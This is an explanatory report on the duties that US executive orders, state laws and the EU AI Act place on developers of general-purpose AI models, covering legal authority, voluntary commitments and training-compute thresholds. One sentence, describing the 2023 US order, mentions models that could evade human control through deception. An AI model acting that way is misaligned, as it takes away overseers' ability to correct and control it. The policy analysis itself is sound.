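# Obligations on general-purpose AI model developers under national executive orders and the EU AI Act

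## The two regimes and how they came about

Companies that train general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, face demands from both the European Union and the United States. The EU has a statute, the AI Act, that requires these companies to document and test their models, manage risks and report incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The United States has no federal statute on AI models. Its presidents have instead relied on executive orders, voluntary agreements with the leading companies, and powers that federal agencies already held for other purposes. The US demands changed when a new president took office in 2025, and they changed again during 2026.

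### Models, systems and developers

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains the model by running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting the weights until the outputs are good enough to use. Unlike a model that does one job, such as reading number plates, a general-purpose model does many. The AI Act's definition, quoted in the European Commission's questions and answers on the law, covers a model that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that companies can build into a variety of products.

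An AI system is a product built from a model and at least a user interface, usually along with standing instructions, content filters and connections to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on GPT models, which other companies also use in products they sell. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies, made a similar distinction. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) describes a model as "a component of an information system" and a system as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI.

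The developer is the company that trains a model and releases it. (The AI Act uses "provider", a legal term with its own scope.) ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, lists application programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies among the forms of release. With a programming interface, other companies send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still change the model or withdraw it. The developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

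Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A computer's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. Regulators find training compute convenient because developers can estimate it before a model is finished, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. It is only a rough guide to capability, since a better training method gets more out of the same number of operations. Both regimes have used it to sort models. The Commission's guidelines start at 10^23 FLOP, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

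### Why the rules reach the developer

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI systems by their use rather than regulating the underlying models. It banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on others such as recruitment, and set lighter transparency duties for chatbots. That approach suits a product with a known purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity took legislators by surprise. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the finished law, traces the provisions on general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI after the first draft.

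The argument for regulating developers is that one model can be used in thousands of products. If the model readily helps users break into computer networks, any of those products may do the same. The firms selling them had no part in training the model and often cannot see its training data, so rules on products alone would make these firms responsible for problems they lack the information to address.

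One objection to placing duties on developers is that harm often depends on the use, which the developer may not foresee. For that reason, EU legislators kept the rules on uses when they added rules on models. A second objection is that heavy duties on a handful of developers may slow the whole industry. President Trump takes this view in the opening of his June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), where he credits American growth in AI to the removal of "bureaucratic constraints".

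American policy on model developers also began from a different concern, national security. The 2023 order singled out "dual-use foundation models", large and broadly applicable models that could, for example, help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The June 2026 order is narrower and concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. The EU instead bases its rules on generality, giving developers of every general-purpose model some duties and developers of the most capable models more.

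### Executive orders and EU regulations

An executive order is a directive from the president that, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. The government numbers these orders and publishes them in the Federal Register, its official journal. An order normally affects a private company only through what officials do in response.

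The June 2026 order, for example, mainly assigns officials tasks with deadlines. Within 30 days, the Treasury Secretary was to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and within 60 days, several agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to certain models. A developer that stays out of the framework does not violate the order, which expressly disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing of new models. An order can have stronger effects on companies where Congress has already given an agency power over them. A later president can revoke an order by signing a new one.

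The AI Act is an EU regulation, a law that the Commission proposes and the European Parliament and the Council (where the governments of the member states sit) adopt. It binds companies directly in every member state, without any national law to put it into effect. Under Article 2, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so it covers American developers that sell there. To change the Act, the institutions must go through the legislative procedure again, as they did in 2026.

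### Timeline

| Date | Regime | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | US | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | US | President Biden signs the 2023 order (Executive Order 14110) |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | EU | Parliament, then Council, adopt the AI Act; it enters into force on 1 August 2024 |
| 20 January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
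| 23 January 2025 | US | Executive Order 14179 sets a policy of "global AI dominance" and calls for an action plan |
| July 2025 | EU | The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show compliance |
| July 2025 | US | President Trump releases the action plan and signs further orders, including one on biased models in government and one on AI exports |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | The duties on general-purpose models start to apply |
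| December 2025 | US | Executive Order 14365 calls for a national policy framework on AI |
| 2 June 2026 | US | The June 2026 order (Executive Order 14409) starts work on voluntary pre-release access |
| 27 July 2026 | EU | The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission's powers to enforce the model duties begin |
| 29 September 2026 | US | Executive Order 14434 replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage |
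| 29 September 2026 | US | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

### The American course

The American regime began with voluntary commitments made in July 2023 by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information on risks with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, study societal risks such as bias, and apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

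That list already includes much of what governments now want from developers, but it doesn't cover copyright or the disclosure of training data, on which the EU later imposed obligations. It also sets no deadlines, penalties or standard for sufficient testing. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

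The 2023 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs 36 pages. Most of it assigned tasks to agencies, such as writing testing guidelines and building test environments, but it also provided for developers of the largest models to report to the government. In July 2024, agencies reported that they had finished every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which also announced that Apple had become the sixteenth company to make the voluntary commitments. The order was revoked six months later.

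President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. (The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December 2025 order, attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January, which came three days later.) The 2025 orders placed few demands on developers. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), one of the July orders stops the federal government from using models with ideological biases. That order affects developers as suppliers to the government. The December order was aimed mainly at state AI laws.

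The June 2026 order still condemns burdensome regulation, but it also acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. The administration had discarded its predecessor's reporting rules, but it now wanted to see some models before their release, by agreement with developers.

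The Accord of 29 September continued the voluntary approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which describes the Accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for future laws or regulations. In form, at least, American policy had returned to that of July 2023, when company leaders made promises at the White House. Four of the seven companies that made those promises also signed the Accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

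### The European course

The EU's path has been slower and steadier. Legislators staggered the AI Act's start, with the bans on certain practices applying from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Commission's power to open formal investigations and impose sanctions began on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, so for the first year it could not fine a developer that ignored the model duties. Developers used that year to prepare, with help from the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines.

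The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), amended the Act a week before that date. According to its preamble, the main reason was that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected. The amendment postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit assessment, to December 2027 or August 2028.

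The amendment did not postpone the AI Act's duties for model developers, which had by then been in force for almost a year. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, counts eleven changes and finds that none of them rolled back a rule already in force. The amendment also widened the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office now also supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both.

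### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

Some American documents from late 2026 refer to "Super Intelligence" or "SI" because Executive Order 14434 directs federal agencies to use these terms instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, to the extent the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

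The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. "Superintelligence" in a federal document can therefore include a simple program that scores loan applications, although the technology industry usually uses the term for a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), calls the immediate change linguistic and expects organisations to need two vocabularies, often for the same systems.

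The new terminology does not alter what a developer has to do, and any substantive change would need Congress. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and possible changes to existing laws. Usage remains mixed. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of the State and Energy Departments. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

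A developer that sells in both markets has to work out whether each regime's rules cover its models, what those rules require, and what happens if it does not comply.

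## What gives each rule its legal force

The AI Act is a law that developers must follow. The US president addresses executive orders to officials, so a developer that disregards one usually breaks no law. An order can bind a private company only if a statute authorizes it, and Congress wrote most of the available statutes long before anyone trained a general-purpose AI model.

### Why an order needs a statute

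The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. Article II gives the president powers such as commanding the armed forces and supervising the executive branch, but no general power over private business. In 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court found no basis for the seizure in the Constitution or in any statute, and the mills went back to their owners.

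An old statute with broad wording may not be enough to authorise executive action. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that the executive holds a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Mark and Scher (2025) favour letting an agency approve or refuse the release of AI models, but conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would first have to pass new legislation.

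A president has several partial substitutes for new legislation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) listed them while the 2023 order was still in force and estimated how likely the government was to use each. The four that matter most to developers are the Defense Production Act, export controls, federal purchasing and voluntary agreements.

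### The Defense Production Act

The 2023 order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), three parts of the Act remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to demand information from industry, which the 2023 order used.

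That power is in section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a large developer, but the prison term may concern its executives. The president must first issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of each inquiry, and that no responsible agency already holds adequate data. If a company requests confidentiality, the government may publish the information only if the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence.

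Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about a model, but not set a safety standard or hold back a release. The information must serve the administration or enforcement of the Act itself. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) read Title VII as a set of supporting provisions, suited to finding weak points in supply chains, and argue that compelled disclosure of a model fits none of the Act's titles. No court had settled how far section 705 reaches into AI development by the time President Trump revoked the 2023 order.

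Title I of the Defense Production Act is much more forceful. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein reads this as a threat to use Title I and distinguishes between the demands it might support. The government can clearly require a company to fill government orders first for a product it already sells. It is less clear that the government can demand the same model without usage restrictions, because Anthropic could argue that an unrestricted Claude is a product it does not offer. An order to retrain the model would be even harder to defend. Commerce Department regulations let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

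All three demands concern what a company supplies to the government. Title I also contains a power to allocate materials and services, which comes closer to controlling a model's release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may use this power only after finding that the material is scarce and critical to national defence. Model weights are hard to describe as scarce, since anyone who holds them can copy them, but the chips that run them might fit the description. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour.

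The Act is also temporary. Most of its powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted as part of a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the law was signed in early September. A pending House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the Title I priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. Section 705's own wording keeps it in force for two years after the rest of the Act expires, although a note in the Code also refers to the general expiry date.

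### Export control and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can add items to its control list by rule, or tell a single company in writing that it needs a licence. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so the department can act fast. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration used the Act to require licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, but it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

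Export law governs what crosses the border or reaches foreigners, so the Commerce Department cannot use it to demand safety tests for a model that a company offers only to Americans. This limit is weaker in practice because the large developers serve the whole world and employ many foreign nationals, so a licence requirement can disrupt an entire release. Open models are a larger gap, because the regulations generally exclude software that a company has already published, including weights that anyone can download.

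The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a related source of authority. It lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, drew on this law for rules on American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Secretary to propose that these companies report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models, and that their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. The legal authority for these rules depended on the link to foreign customers. Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would let a president stretch the 1977 law, or the Communications Act of 1934, into a review system for American companies' own models.

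### Federal purchasing

The government can also set terms as a customer. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president prescribe purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency, and agencies write the terms into contracts. The July 2025 order against ideological bias in models works this way, and some contract terms now cover documentation. The armed forces have their own purchasing rules. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth gave his department 180 days in January 2026 to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

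When an executive order sets conditions for federal contracts, a developer takes on those duties by signing a contract, and one that does not sell to the government has none of them. Courts also check whether a condition is closely enough related to purchasing. When President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, several appeals courts refused to let the requirement take effect because they doubted that the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 authorized it. A rule that used contracts to control how a developer releases models to everyone else would be open to the same challenge.

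### Agreement, and section 3(c) of the June 2026 order

Voluntary testing needs the least legal authority. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, can examine a model because the developer chooses to hand it over. In May 2026, Ball and Frazier proposed adding a testing period of two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the government's cybersecurity agency could use its existing powers under the Homeland Security Act, including an emergency fund, to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. They thought the biggest uncertainty was whether companies would agree, but they saw reasons for companies to do so, since one that skipped the tests could be blamed for any attack that followed.

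The June 2026 order also relies on agreement. Section 3 sets out the voluntary framework for pre-release access. Under section 3(c) of the Federal Register text, officials cannot treat the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" that developers would have to satisfy before building a new model or making it available to others.

The disclaimer limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies, so the Commerce Department can still require an export licence. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer. To challenge an agency's action, it would have to show that the agency had exceeded its powers under a statute or the Constitution.

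Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the president gave up nothing with section 3(c), because he had no power to impose licensing on his own. He would have needed to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new law from Congress, and courts would quickly block a permitting scheme that had neither. The order's text supports the first part of this argument. It opens with a general appeal to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute as the basis for section 3, whereas the 2023 order named both the Defense Production Act and the emergency powers law. The prediction about the courts is probably right as well, but it applies only to this order. A later order could name a statute, and judges would then have to decide whether that statute authorizes licensing.

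Companies may still have reasons to take part. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* stresses what the leading developers stand to gain, since they help design the framework and help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, while smaller rivals do not. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) instead points to the pressure to join, because courts and customers may start to treat a voluntary scheme as the normal standard of care once most of an industry has joined. Both forecasts were made soon after the signing, and the Accord that six companies signed in September is consistent with either.

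### The free-speech objection

A statute from Congress would settle the question of authority, but a licence requirement could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. If releasing a model is a form of publishing, requiring a licence to release one might be a prior restraint.

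The main precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish a program he had written as an academic project. He sued, and a federal district court accepted that his code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but its decision never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the reasoning covers only part of an AI model. Researchers write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them with one another, so the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms. Model weights are closer to instructions for a machine, and people don't use them to exchange ideas. The text a model produces may be protected as the speech of the person using it.

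First Amendment protection would still allow some forms of licensing. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a scheme with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The level of scrutiny would depend on what the scheme tests for. A rule that applies regardless of content has to be substantially related to an important government interest. A rule that singles out certain content, such as instructions for biological weapons, has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. National security can meet that stricter test, as the Supreme Court found in 2010 when it upheld a ban on giving training and advice to terrorist groups. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because under the Pentagon Papers decision of 1971 the government would have to prove that publication would surely cause direct,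 immediate and irreparable harm.

Much of this is informed guesswork, since the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or a language model's output is speech. The free-speech objection can also arise when the government wants to change a model rather than stop it. Rozenshtein notes that an order to retrain a model without its safeguards might force the developer to express values it rejects.

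### State laws and the December 2025 order

American developers face some binding rules written for advanced models, but these come from the states, which can regulate business without permission from Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), these laws impose governance, transparency and incident-reporting duties intended to limit catastrophic harm. California can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

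President Trump's December 2025 order targets state AI laws in general but, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, does not itself override any of them. It directs the Departments of Justice and Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to act against them. The order gives three reasons: differing state rules make compliance difficult, some rules may force developers to build ideological bias into models, and state regulation interferes with interstate commerce.

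The order's litigation provision has produced the clearest result. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Pillsbury reports that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That is the only state law the order names, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, which lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the other possible targets. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by high-risk systems, so overturning it would not remove the duties that California and New York place on frontier developers.

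The funding branch puts financial pressure on states. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and declare those states ineligible for certain remaining funds from a federal broadband programme. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it also told all agencies to consider reserving discretionary grants for states that don't pass conflicting laws or that agree not to enforce them. It is hard to tell how much this threat has achieved. A state that loses a grant keeps its law, so developers there have the same duties as before.

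A federal disclosure standard would affect California and New York most directly, because their laws are largely about disclosure. The FCC had 90 days from the Commerce list to open a proceeding on such a standard, which would override conflicting state rules. Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* put the deadline at 9 June 2026. A binding rule would normally still need a proposal and public comment, and could then be challenged in court. The commission's powers come mainly from the Communications Act, which Congress wrote for telephone and broadcasting companies.

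Congress could override state laws outright, and the order directed White House officials to draft a recommendation for such a law. The White House published its proposals for a single national standard in March 2026, and a bipartisan discussion draft in early June would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws, but Congress has passed no such statute. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress intervenes, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) concluded within days of the order. The June 2026 order does not address state AI laws. A developer that declines every federal invitation may still have to publish a safety framework under California law.

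### How the AI Act binds developers outside Europe

The AI Act is based on the EU treaties, mainly the power to harmonise rules for the internal market, and does not depend on an earlier statute. It imposes duties directly on developers of general-purpose models.

The Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A Californian company that lets French businesses send requests to its model has done this, and so has a Chinese company that offers its weights for download in the EU as part of its business. A developer can avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU. If it has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a product and sells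 it there anyway, that company counts as the provider under the Commission's guidelines.

Under Article 54, a developer established outside the EU must appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and gives the AI Office information on request. The AI Office can raise any compliance question with the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. This gives the regulator someone within reach of European law, although the duties remain the developer's own. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free and open-source models need not appoint a representative unless the model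 poses systemic risk.

### The legal status of the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice in a process that the AI Office organised. Developers do not have to sign it. The Act lets them rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards. Those standards carry more legal weight because a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, while following the code creates no such presumption. In August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

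A developer that refuses to sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission then assesses. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both still had to meet all the duties the Act places on their models. The Accord in Washington is more fully voluntary, because a company that stays out has no underlying federal duty to meet by other means.

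### Executive instruments in China and India

American law makes executive orders a weak tool against private companies, but executives in other countries have more power to bind them. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect that August. The national legislature did not vote on the measures, but they bind companies because they rest on existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which also supply penalties. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have duties concerning training data and content, and services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply.

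On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry cited platforms' duties under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and its rules, but those rules contained no licensing system for AI models. After start-ups and investors protested, a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still called for labelling unreliable models.

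### How long each rule lasts

American executive orders can end as quickly as the Indian requirement did. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a series of orders on notices to workers about their rights, with reversals in 1993, 2001 and 2009, each within weeks of a new president taking office. President Trump needed only a signature to revoke the 2023 order on AI, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Regulations that an agency has completed under an order are more durable because the agency normally has to follow a formal procedure to repeal them. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation on reporting by AI developers in September 2024 but had not completed it when the order was revoked, so there was little left to repeal.

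The EU took just over eight months to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to the amendment's entry into force in July 2026. That was fast by EU standards, and the approaching August deadline added pressure. The Commission can change some parts of the regime faster. It can revise its guidelines on its own, and it can update certain thresholds and documentation lists through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The duties themselves change only when the Parliament and the Council agree, which gives developers time to prepare but also keeps a badly designed duty in force for longer.

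## Which models and developers are covered

The AI Act sorts models mainly by training compute, but the Commission can add models below the threshold or exempt models above it. The 2023 US order also used compute, with a main threshold ten times higher. The June 2026 US order uses a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems. A developer can therefore estimate how EU law will treat a model before training starts, but has to ask the US government whether the June 2026 order covers it.

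### General-purpose models and the 10^23 FLOP test

A general-purpose model under the AI Act must have "significant generality", but the Act's definition sets no numerical threshold for this. It excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb, because nobody can list every task that a general model should manage. A model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights) on a large dataset. The Act's preamble treats models with at least one billion parameters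 as general.

The definition overrides the rule in unusual cases. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech meets both parts of the rule, but it isn't general-purpose because it does only one job. A chess program trained with the same compute doesn't meet the rule because it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind developers or the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

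### How to count training compute

For a standard language model, developers can use a simple approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to calculate how each parameter should change.

Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples is an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. With either method, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

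A model's parameter count alone does not show whether it passes the compute threshold. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters, passes it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

For the higher, systemic-risk threshold, developers have to count the compute used for almost everything that adds to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and generating private synthetic data. If a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments, the training of separate models that score answers, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where a small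 model learns from a larger one.

### The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

A systemic-risk model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. Developers allocate computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that a model will exceed this threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

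A developer can contest the presumption in the same notification, most directly by showing that the model is less capable than the leading models. It can use benchmark results or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The European Commission also advises including details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The burden of proof is on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't help the developer's case because, in the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

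The standard rises over time because a model is compared with the most advanced models of the day. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024. A new model of similar ability would be far behind the most advanced models in December 2026, so its developer would have a reasonable case for exemption.

The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much more capable.

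### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

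- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training dataset
- training compute, or related measures such as the cost, duration and energy use of training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
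- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria measure a model's reach rather than its abilities. The Commission could therefore consider designating a model with fairly modest abilities if thousands of European businesses depend on it. The extra duties begin when the Commission notifies the developer of the designation. Six months later, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

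### The thresholds in the 2023 order

The 2023 order described dangerous models and set provisional numerical thresholds. The text archived by AGORA defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that has dangerous capabilities or could easily be modified to have them. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

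The order told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than language models, so nearly all of them would have fallen below the general threshold.

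A separate threshold applied to computing clusters. Any company or person that acquired, developed or possessed one had to report it if the machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at the peak speed per chip given in the Commission's guidelines. At half its peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

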